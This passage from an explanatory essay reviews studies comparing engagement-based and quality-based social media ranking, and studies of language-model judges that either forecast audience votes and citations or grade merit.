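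In the 2020 experiment, the share of views going to untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram under the chronological feed. The platforms' usual rankers include quality terms as well as engagement predictions, such as penalties for spam and clickbait, and a chronological feed loses many of these terms. Their absence could explain much of the rise, so the result does not show that engagement ranking had been finding better posts.

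### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people on whether they wanted the tweets that Twitter's ranker chose for them. In February 2023, 806 users installed an extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-based feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet's content, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

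Overall, people wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. But among political tweets, they wanted the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 SD. If anger scores followed a normal distribution, the average engagement-ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 SD. People felt worse about their political opponents after reading the engagement-ranked tweets.

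The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences, or what people say they want. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly 20 tweets made up the new feed. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and its tweets left people happier.

However, nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A Democrat might reject tweets that insult Democrats but want more that insult Republicans. The new feed also didn't significantly change how people felt about either side, compared with the engagement feed. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without increasing people's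 exposure to their own side.

The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets, and Twitter had already selected half of them for engagement. A larger pool might contain more civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The simulation also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform has to predict most of them. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and real answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation in those answers.

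### Using a language model to find partisan hostility

An evaluator can also assess what a post contains without predicting anyone's reaction. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to check political posts on X for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these features.

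This is a narrow merit target because the standard leaves out most of what makes a post good. It ignores accuracy, for example, so a friendly post that is wrong can rank above a hostile one that is accurate.

The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024. Everyone saw their normal feed for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for one group and added hostile posts for another, and each group had its own randomly assigned control group. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

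In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger, by 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by nearly 4. These effects had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Showing people fewer hostile posts seems to have reduced usage only slightly. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in visits, time spent or rates of liking and sharing, though the estimates pointed to lower engagement. Science published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to The Decoder, the published version found that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that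 they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see.

### Five rankers on three platforms

A week is too short to show whether such effects last. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed people's desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers.

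| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and lowers insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
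| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds news on topics that suit the user, from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 SD |

The polarisation measure combines people's feelings about the two parties with how comfortable they would be having friends from the other party. It fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankers, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades.

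The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and three changed significantly. The fall in polarisation is the least certain of the three, because it was significant only at the 5% level, and ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. But the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect. The experiment did not change feeds on people's phones, so a platform that changed every feed might see a larger effect.

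People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X, so X's own ranking was evidently not maximizing their time there on desktop. Diverse Approval was the only ranker that reduced time on X, even though its instruction explicitly asked for engaging posts. This may be because it predicted what the average partisan would like, and few users match that average.

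*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, found that people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD). Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this. Both added posts from accounts that people didn't follow, and may have pushed out posts they valued. Well-being and support for partisan violence did not change significantly, and the team found no effects in answers to the questions it put in people's feeds each week.

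A feed can become less hostile without adding unfamiliar material. Northwestern University researchers recruited 2,000 Republicans and Democrats on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, and assigned each to one of three ranking algorithms for two months around the same election (Northwestern IPR). One ranked by engagement. Another reduced the reach of accounts that engagement ranking usually over-amplifies, without judging the content of posts (Kellogg Insight). People with this feed saw less toxic content, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did (Northwestern University, 2026).

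Other platforms may lose more by removing toxic posts. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid such posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements.

### When words, behaviour and attitudes disagree

A feed can do well on one outcome and badly on another. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people became slightly less hostile to the other party but reported slightly worse experiences. In the Twitter audit, the feed built from stated preferences made people happier but did not make them fairer to their opponents. Facebook's first "bad for the world" model showed people fewer posts they objected to, but they also visited less often.

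That last result is ambiguous. People may have still wanted the arguments they condemned in the survey, like the guest with the potato chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' paper, or they may have found what they wanted sooner and left satisfied.

None of these outcomes directly measures merit. People can enjoy a feed, use it often and feel warmly towards their opponents while believing false things. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge came closest to testing this, with a quiz on current news. None of its rankers, including the one that added factual news, significantly improved people's scores.

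### Community Notes: changing whose approval counts

Community Notes, which Twitter first called Birdwatch, uses audience reaction to check facts. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X displays a note publicly if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

The algorithm doesn't ask raters about their politics. It works out from their past ratings who tends to disagree with whom, and places each rater and each note on a scale. In simplified form, it explains a rating this way:

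rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

The formula estimates a note's general helpfulness after accounting for lenient raters and for people who support notes from their own side. X uses this estimate to decide which notes to show.

Suppose two notes each get 100 ratings, from raters who are equally lenient:

| Note | Raters on the left who find it helpful | Raters on the right who find it helpful | All raters |
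|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 78% |
| B | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 70% |

Note A wins a simple vote. If raters on the left have a position of 1 and those on the right a position of −1, Note A's slant is (0.95 − 0.10)/2, or 0.425. The part of its rating that both sides share is (0.95 + 0.10)/2, or 0.525. Note B has no slant and a shared part of 0.70, so the algorithm ranks it higher.

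There is some evidence that ranking content by its appeal to diverse groups works. Cunningham and colleagues report that Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that notes with approval from diverse raters were rated as more helpful and did better at correcting false information. In 2020 Facebook found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher in quality than those that attracted only like-minded people. Both companies were studying their own platforms. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) reports "varying success" for such algorithms at X and elsewhere.

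The example also shows how the method can fail. Note A might accurately correct a false claim that people on the right want to believe. Its ratings would then look the same as a slanted note's, and X wouldn't show it. The opposite error is also possible, because people who disagree about politics can share a mistake, such as missing the double counting in the charity post. The misleading post can also spread before ratings from both sides arrive. The method therefore probably works best on errors that neither side has a strong reason to defend.

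### Non-engagement signals and retention

A company may accept fewer clicks if its users keep coming back. Platforms call this retention and measure it by counting visits or active users over weeks or months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by predicted engagement retains users much better than chronological order does, and that adding quality scores often improves retention further.

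Two experiments show why the length of a test matters. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, and the largest effects came from no longer penalising clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks and rose only later.

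Platforms usually test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so they could reject a change whose benefits appear later. The fall in visits in Facebook's "bad for the world" test might also have been temporary, although the published account gives no evidence that it was. The same recovery may not happen when a platform demotes misinformation, because a persuasive false claim, unlike clickbait, may never disappoint the people who click on it.

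Many workshop participants reported that quality and engagement were negatively related, particularly for posts about politics and health. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. But a platform can't measure how quality and engagement are related from the posts it displays. A post usually reaches the feed because it scores well on predicted engagement, quality or both. Among displayed posts, high engagement will therefore tend to go with low quality even if the two are unrelated across all available posts.

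The evidence for ranking by survey answers is weaker. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them "worth your time" reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said privately that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention.

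Meta has since tried letting users of Threads, its text-based social network, ask for what they want in their own words, such as "more NBA news" or "less politics". The system then looks for posts that fit. In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the LLM judge that decides whether a post matches a request. Human raters agreed with it on 84 of the 89 posts it had judged relevant. People used Threads between 4% and 9% more in the week after making a request than in the week before.

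That increase may have little to do with the new feed, because the study had no comparison group. A basketball fan is likely to ask for more basketball when the season starts, and would probably have opened Threads more often that week anyway. Wang and colleagues propose an experiment that would carry out the requests of only a random half of users. It would mainly test whether people got what they had asked for.

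## Studies that compare language models' forecasts and quality scores

Changing a feed's target usually means building a new ranker, but changing a language model's target can be as simple as editing a line of the prompt from "predict how readers will vote" to "assess how good this is". Studies published since 2024 suggest that this edit has some effect, but that scores for either target can drift towards the other. Models told to write what will be popular produce answers that look well reasoned, and models told to apply a stated standard still tend to favour what people usually choose.

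### Quality scores checked against karma

Brooks, Botas and Gordon had language models forecast the karma of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and grade the same posts on six measures of epistemic quality, such as how well a post's evidence supports its claims. The models also graded qualities that aren't necessarily desirable, including how much debate a post would provoke and how attention-grabbing its title was.

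The models' scores depended to some extent on whether the instruction asked for quality or controversy. The quality scores correlated more closely with karma and the controversy scores with comment counts, so the controversy scores can't have been just a repeat of the quality scores.

The quality scores are harder to compare with the karma forecast because the model that made the forecast also received some of the other scores and the karma of related earlier posts. Any difference between the two outputs could come from this extra information rather than the instruction.

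Botas checked the quality scores against karma because he expected better graders to follow it more closely, up to a limit set by noise and by how well voters judge posts. He thought the graders hadn't reached that limit, but nobody knows where it is. Suppose a perfect judge of reasoning would have a correlation of 0.4 with karma. A grader that goes from 0.2 to 0.3 may be getting better at judging reasoning or at predicting what Forum readers like. A grader that reaches 0.5 must be picking up something other than reasoning. Someone who doesn't know the limit is 0.4 would count both increases as progress. Botas also asked readers whether they would accept tuning graders on karma. Tuning on karma would make the problem worse because it would turn the check into a training target.

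Botas also found that the correlations were about the same for posts from before and after the end of the models' training data, so the models probably hadn't memorised the karma. But he acknowledged that a post's text can reveal its author, which helps to predict votes. The models' estimates of authors' fame correlated slightly more with the quality scores than with the scores related to engagement. This may mean that good authors become famous on the Forum, or that a famous name raises a post's quality score.

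One reader noticed that a news update with job listings scored highly for epistemic quality, and the rubrics may explain why. Botas left out accuracy because he found it hard to define in a way a model could apply. The rubrics do cover whether a post is clear and gives readers the right amount of detail, and a tidy list of vacancies can do well on both without making an argument. One odd score doesn't discredit the rest, but comparing the scores with karma would not reveal this kind of error when readers upvote useful announcements.

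Karma is also a questionable measure of reasoning quality. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, the Forum user rohinmshah warned that any given high-karma post has a non-trivial chance of containing significant reasoning errors, meaning clear errors that the author could probably have avoided with what they already knew.

### The same essays under two instructions

The blogger philosophybear's small experiment in *I’ve Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply* comes closest to testing the effect of the instruction alone. It used 57 essays from a review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose readers had voted on the entries. Two of Anthropic's models, the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus, read the essays in pairs and scored each from 0 to 10, where 5 meant a typical contest entry. Each essay appeared in ten pairs, and its final score was the average.

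This prompt called for a judgement of merit and didn't mention the blog's readers. The average of the two models' scores still had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Four of the readers' five finalists were among the models' top five. The models ranked the other finalist, an essay about early clinical trials, nineteenth. The blogger guesses that it did well in the contest because many of the blog's readers have a medical background. Knowing that would help a forecaster, but it has little to do with the essay's quality.

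Opus then scored the essays again, this time predicting how each would perform with this particular audience instead of judging "quality in the abstract". These predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the readers' ranking, higher than that of Opus's quality scores. The p-value for the difference was about 0.1, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten if the two sets of scores predicted the ranking equally well. The exact ranks of nearly half the essays were also unknown.

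Besides giving a different instruction, the forecasting prompt required Opus to write about 120 words on each essay's likely reception before scoring it, whereas the quality prompt allowed only scores. Perhaps Opus would have matched the readers just as well if it had first written 120 words on each essay's quality.

The forecasts favoured essays with stereotypically masculine content, with a correlation of about 0.35, but the readers' ranking showed no such tendency. The quality scores apparently didn't have this error. Opus may have relied on a stereotype of the blog's audience. The forecasts predicted the contest better, but the blogger suspects they are a worse guide to what an essay deserves. This is plausible, but nobody has collected expert grades for the essays to test it.

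Haiku and Opus also differed under the same quality prompt. Opus tended to rank essays with an unusual form higher than Haiku did, and readers' rankings of these essays were closer to Haiku's. When a prompt asks a model to judge quality without defining it, the ranking depends on the model's own standard.

No published experiment appears to have changed only the instruction while keeping the model, items, supplied information and answer format the same. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. The contest experiment cost about 250 Australian dollars, including several mistakes and repeats.

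The Unjournal's AI reviewer both rates research papers and predicts which tier of journal will publish them. Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, point out that the journal's tier reflects where a paper is published, not its true quality. But the model gives its ratings and predictions in a single response, so one may influence the other.

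### Writing for votes

The models' choices of essays mostly matched those of the contest readers. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, found much less agreement on question-and-answer sites. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Quora, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu. Answers to popular questions get more votes, so they compared each answer only with others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. They then chose 900 questions for closer study and, for each question, took one answer from each level.

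Several methods then ranked the four answers to each question:

| Method | Average rank correlation with votes | How often it picked the most popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT as judge | −0.127 | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek as judge | −0.080 | 14.1% |
| Llama as judge | −0.004 | 8.2% |
| Claude as judge | 0.182 | 16.4% |
| Predictor using a general numerical summary of the text | 0.214 | 32.4% |
| Predictor using logic, affect and expression | 0.359 | 43.5% |

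For the last method, a DeepSeek model scored each answer on logic (such as strength of evidence), affect (such as emotional intensity) and expression (such as whether it contained quotable lines). A small statistical model then learned from real votes how to combine these scores. The judges had no training on votes, so the comparison favours the predictor.

The judges picked the most popular answer less often than the 25% expected from guessing. Tied scores may be part of the reason, since a judge that gives most answers the same score can't rank them well by any standard. Two of the judges had a median correlation of 0.258, the value that results when a judge gives three of the four answers the same score and places the fourth slightly out of order.

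The meaning of the low correlations also depends on the judges' instructions. Zhang and colleagues print seven prompts in their appendix, but the judges' prompt isn't among them. If the models were told to forecast votes, the low correlations show that they forecast poorly. If they were told to assess quality, the correlations show that they applied a different standard from the voters, who could be wrong about which answers are good.

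Another part of the study gave a clear instruction to models from the same four families, which this time wrote answers themselves. The prompt set one of four target levels, from "bottom-ranked" to "highly viral", and told the model to rely on its own understanding of what the platform prefers. At higher target levels, the models included more claims, evidence and step-by-step justification.

On subjective questions, the logic score of DeepSeek's answers had a correlation of 0.64 with the target level. Among real answers to the same questions, however, engagement had a correlation of −0.08 with the logic score and 0.22 with the expression score. Voters thus didn't favour explicit reasoning, though they hardly punished it. A predictor trained on the models' answers ranked other answers by models with a correlation of 0.947, but it did no better than chance on real answers.

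Here, predicting audience reaction came closer to judging merit, or at least its outward signs. The logic score doesn't measure factual accuracy, so a long chain of reasons that ends in a mistake could still score well.

Besides using votes to measure what people like, Zhang and colleagues showed 100 annotators recruited from a university pairs of answers, one from a real user and one that a model had written for a target level. The annotators said which they would prefer to "like or endorse". The majority chose the model's answer in 60.4% of the 134 pairs, even though the majority thought the real user's answer looked more human in 93.3% of all pairs.

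Two measures of reaction therefore gave conflicting results. The annotators were paid to choose between two answers, which they read side by side without seeing votes or authors' names. Someone scrolling through Reddit may read only the top answer and upvote it because it's funny. Answers posted early also have an advantage, even when they're compared only with other answers to the same question. A model that writes careful answers when told to write viral ones might be predicting the annotators' reactions quite well and the site users' badly.

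### Criteria that point away from the usual choice

If vague instructions leave the model to choose the standard, stating the standard should help. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested how closely judges follow explicit criteria. They used 10,794 comparisons on creative or everyday questions from LMArena, a website where people put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. Two annotators checked 50 pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them.

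GPT-4o read each pair and wrote two sets of criteria, one under which the first answer would win and one under which the second would. For instance, a preference for in-depth analysis may favour one answer, and a preference for brevity the other. The researchers could then test a judge twice on the same pair. In one test the criteria favoured the answer that the user had chosen, and in the other they favoured the answer that the user had rejected. On 980 pairs from topics held back for testing, the judges followed the criteria this often:

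| Judge | Criteria favour the user's choice | Criteria favour the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3% | 85.2% |
| Jia and colleagues' own 4-billion-parameter model | 97.0% | 97.5% |

GPT-4.1 made about 42 errors when the criteria agreed with the user and about 105 when they didn't. Jia and colleagues think that the judges learned the crowd's usual preferences in training and still apply them when told to use another standard. This is the opposite of the drift that Zhang and colleagues found, because the judges shift from a stated standard toward predicted popularity.

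The researchers trained their own model to apply criteria of this kind, and it did equally well in both tests. This suggests the criteria contained enough information to identify the right answer, even if the rejected answers had fewer good points and it was harder to write criteria that clearly favoured them. The model's training criteria also came from GPT-4o, so it may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's phrasing, but this alone probably doesn't explain the gap in the other judges' results.

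The lean is fairly small when the criteria are clear, but it may matter more when they conflict. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced some of the criteria with ones that favoured the other answer. GPT-4.1 then chose correctly in only 72.1% of pairs where the remaining criteria favoured the answer the user had rejected. Real rubrics often contain such conflicts, for example by rewarding both completeness and brevity.

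*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) found that detailed instructions made little difference to how well language models' quality scores matched human ratings. The study gave the judges either a general request to rate quality, the name of a criterion such as "logicality", or a full rubric that explained when to award each score. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings was 0.414 with the general request, 0.468 with the named criterion and 0.469 with the full rubric. For some aspects of writing quality, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was a better guide to human ratings than the judges' scores. Some judges may therefore partly reward text that resembles their training data.

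The two studies are compatible. Murugadoss and colleagues' rubrics spelled out what a model would probably have taken "logicality" to mean anyway, whereas half of Jia and colleagues' criteria reversed the usual verdict. Instructions can change a score most when they contradict how the model would otherwise judge, which is also when the judges made more mistakes.

The choice of criteria can reverse a ranking of chatbots. Jia and colleagues ranked twelve models with a conventional reward model, which put DeepSeek-R1 first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. When their own model ranked the same chatbots for readers who want concise answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first and DeepSeek-R1 last. If a developer presented either ranking as showing which model writes better, users couldn't tell which readers it was meant for.

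### A judge's favourites in a teaching contest

A judge with a detailed rubric can also fail to distinguish between good items. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between AI systems that make teaching videos. Each system received a topic and a description of a learner, such as a seventh-grader who has never studied genetics. An LLM judge running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,612 videos from 77 teams for accuracy, teaching logic, fit to the learner and engagement. Then 59 paid raters compared pairs of videos from the ten highest-scoring systems.

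The raters ranked the judge's top two systems eighth and tenth. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.17, which for only ten systems is indistinguishable from no relationship. The judge's average scores for the systems all lay between 4.47 and 4.66 out of 5, so tiny differences decided their order. The judge was more useful lower on the scale, where it identified the videos that were off-topic or placeholders.

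The raters were judging merit, since they had to say which video would better help the specified learner to understand the topic, so this does not show a reaction target outperforming a merit target. The raters were not necessarily experts, but a panel of ten teachers, school principals and university professors later ranked the raters' favourite first among the three finalists. The judge had placed it fourth. The panel's ranking gives the raters' order some support, although the panel saw only three systems and its members agreed with one another only moderately.

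The organisers also tested existing human-made videos that a search program had selected for each topic. The judge gave these videos an average of only 2.12 for accuracy, mainly because they missed part of the requested topic. Raters still preferred them to the second-placed system's videos in six of nine comparisons, and to the fifth-placed system's in eight of nine. The raters may have enjoyed the presentation and overlooked what was missing, or the judge may have put too much weight on coverage. Raters explaining their choices mentioned visuals most often (34% of comments), followed by coverage (30%).

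In other areas, language models' quality scores have come closer to human assessments. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, found that in most fields ChatGPT's ratings of journal articles matched people's assessments more closely than some citation-based measures did. For those articles, telling a model to assess quality worked better than counting citations, which are one kind of audience reaction.

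### Agreement on attributes, disagreement on weights

The raters and the judge in the teaching contest may have noticed much the same things about a video but weighted them differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 LLM judges choose the overall winner in each of 50,013 pairs of responses and, separately, compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

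For one question about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two responses was better, although they agreed on what each response offered. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers on insight found response A more insightful.

On pairs where the judges were substantially divided over the winner, two judges agreed on the winner 49.8% of the time and on attributes 84.3% of the time. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 disputed pairs, with 57.6% agreement on the winner and 92.8% on the attributes. Choosing disputed pairs partly explains the low agreement on winners, but it wouldn't by itself produce the high agreement on attributes. The human study was small and covered only two or three selected attributes per pair.

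Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute. The weights were stable for a given judge but differed between judges. One version of Google's Gemma model weighted following instructions more heavily than correctness, and another weighted empathy more heavily than correctness.

Weights alone can turn a merit score into something closer to a vote forecast. Suppose a model grades the charity post and the correction from 1 to 10 for soundness and for liveliness:

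| Post | Soundness | Liveliness | Score if soundness has a weight of 0.8 and liveliness 0.2 | Score if soundness has a weight of 0.2 and liveliness 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous author's post | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Unknown author's correction | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 4.2 |

The model has read both posts the same way each time, and only the weights have changed. If a prompt says "assess quality" or "predict votes" without giving weights, the model uses those it learned in training. This could explain both kinds of drift. A model with weights suited to careful answers would overrate reasoning when predicting Reddit votes, and a model with weights suited to pleasing chatbot users would lean towards those users' usual choice when applying someone else's criteria. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. DeepSeek's overall verdicts were almost unrelated to votes, but its separate scores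 for logic, affect and expression predicted votes fairly well once a statistical model had learned the weights from real votes.

Differences in how judges weight attributes can't explain every disagreement. When two judges in Cao and colleagues' study chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, much less than they agreed on most attributes and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If a judge doesn't notice the double counting in the charity post, giving more weight to soundness won't help.

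When judges already detect the relevant features, changing the weights on those features can change the target with little labeled data. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and learned new weights from the labels in each of 17 datasets. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. For the four judges tested with limited data, 256 labels per dataset were enough to improve agreement. Some of the datasets contain people's preferences and others contain benchmark answers, and the method can be fitted to either just as easily. The same attribute comparisons can therefore serve a reaction target or a merit target, depending on who supplied the labels.

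## Evaluators trained on citations and votes

Expert judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers train evaluators on audience reactions that are already recorded. These include citation counts for research papers and votes on forum posts, both of which are available in the millions.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train an evaluator they named Scientific Judge. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and a paper's potential impact as its expected total number of citations. Under these definitions, someone who forecast citations perfectly would have perfect scientific judgement, even if the most cited papers were wrong.

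### How Scientific Judge learns

The researchers started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, so that neither would have an advantage from being older or in a busier field. One paper in each pair had to have at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap had to be at least 30% of the higher count. A paper with 40 citations could be paired with one that had 28, but not 30. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

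The model reads both papers' titles, abstracts and publication dates, then chooses the one that, in the prompt's wording, "has a higher citation count". It does this eight times for each pair, each time writing out its reasoning and answering A or B. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the average of the eight. The score depends only on the choice of paper, so a judge that picks the right paper for a bad reason still scores 1.

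Both the instruction and the labels therefore set audience reaction as the target. In their introduction, however, Tong and colleagues write that Scientific Judge compares two papers before "choosing the better one".

They tested the judge on each pair twice, with the papers in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for the larger of their two main judges, which has 30 billion parameters:

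| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers kept out of training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge is good at forecasting citations. GPT-5.4, a much more general model, scored 81.6% on the first test without any of this training. Memory of citation counts can't explain the judge's improvement, because its accuracy also rose by about 12 percentage points on papers that appeared after the model Tong and colleagues started from was released. Famous authors can't explain all of the improvement either, because the judge improved by a similar amount on pairs of papers that shared an author, a subfield and a publication quarter. The improvement was also similar on pairs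 with closely matched topics.

### Merit or attention

The last two rows of the table are the most interesting because Tong and colleagues didn't train the judge on either measure. The review scores come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. The attention scores come from Altmetric, which tracks mentions of papers in news, blogs, social media, patents and policy documents. Tong and colleagues conclude that the judge has learned broad patterns of scientific value.

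The judge may have learned to recognise good research, which would improve its results on all three measures, since good papers tend to get more citations, better reviews and more attention. But its results would also improve if it had learned which topics and claims excite people. Reviewers belong to the same community as the researchers who cite papers, and they may also favour a fashionable subject or a bold abstract.

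Training removed about half of the larger judge's errors on review scores and 37% of its errors on attention. For the smaller judge, which has 4 billion parameters, it removed about 41% of the errors on both. The larger judge's gains might suggest that it learned more about merit, but the smaller judge's gains show no such difference, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The ICLR test was also fairly easy. Tong and colleagues removed papers whose reviewers were unsure or divided, then kept only the top and bottom 10% by average rating. The median gap between the two papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10. In their example, a theoretical paper on neural networks with a rating of 10 was paired with a paper on compiling a list of emotional words in Amharic, which had a rating of 0. Almost any sensible standard for judging research would rank the first paper higher. Pairs in which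 the better-reviewed paper had fewer citations would have been much more informative.

Even in that example, the judge reasons about which paper ICLR is more likely to accept, given the conference's preference for theory. Elsewhere it correctly predicts that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models will get more citations than a tool for extracting information from scientific texts, and gives "brand power" as one reason. It also correctly prefers a report on a chatbot with high benchmark scores to a paper with computer-checked proofs, and Tong and colleagues praise it for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". Giving rigor less weight may help predict citations, but it is a poor way to judge whether a paper's results are sound.

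In other examples, the judge's reasoning comes closer to assessing merit. For instance, the judge favours a method for identifying particles because physicists have used it in many later analyses, and usefulness to other researchers is part of a method's merit. But written reasoning is limited evidence of how a model decides, since the model's explanation may not match what determined its answer.

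### Are citing authors qualified judges?

Tong and colleagues justify citation labels by appealing to Hume, who based the standard of taste on the joint verdict of qualified judges. Researchers who cite a paper meet some of his conditions for a qualified judge. They have practice in the field, have read many similar papers, and usually have enough sense to follow an argument.

Citations may be a biased measure of a paper's merit. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers that their own work is sound, rather than for the references' relevance or validity. Statistically significant results that support the citing author's case are especially useful for this. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, also regarded citations as a sign of a source's utility, not its quality.

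A citation doesn't always reflect a judgment of a paper's merit. Someone who only needs a reference for an introductory sentence adds as much to the count as someone who builds on the paper, while an expert who finds a mistake in the paper and doesn't cite it adds nothing. Unlike Hume's judges, who examine a work and say how good it is, researchers aren't asked to rate the papers they cite.

Tong and colleagues also mention Kant's idea of taste as a shared sense that takes account of how others might judge. But Kant meant the possible judgements of others, free from the accidental influences on anyone's actual judgement, whereas citation counts record what particular people did and so reflect those influences.

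### Findings that failed to replicate

Other researchers can test a paper's reliability, independently of its reception, by repeating the study and seeing whether they get the same result. If citing authors were good judges of reliability, papers that replicate should have more citations than papers that don't.

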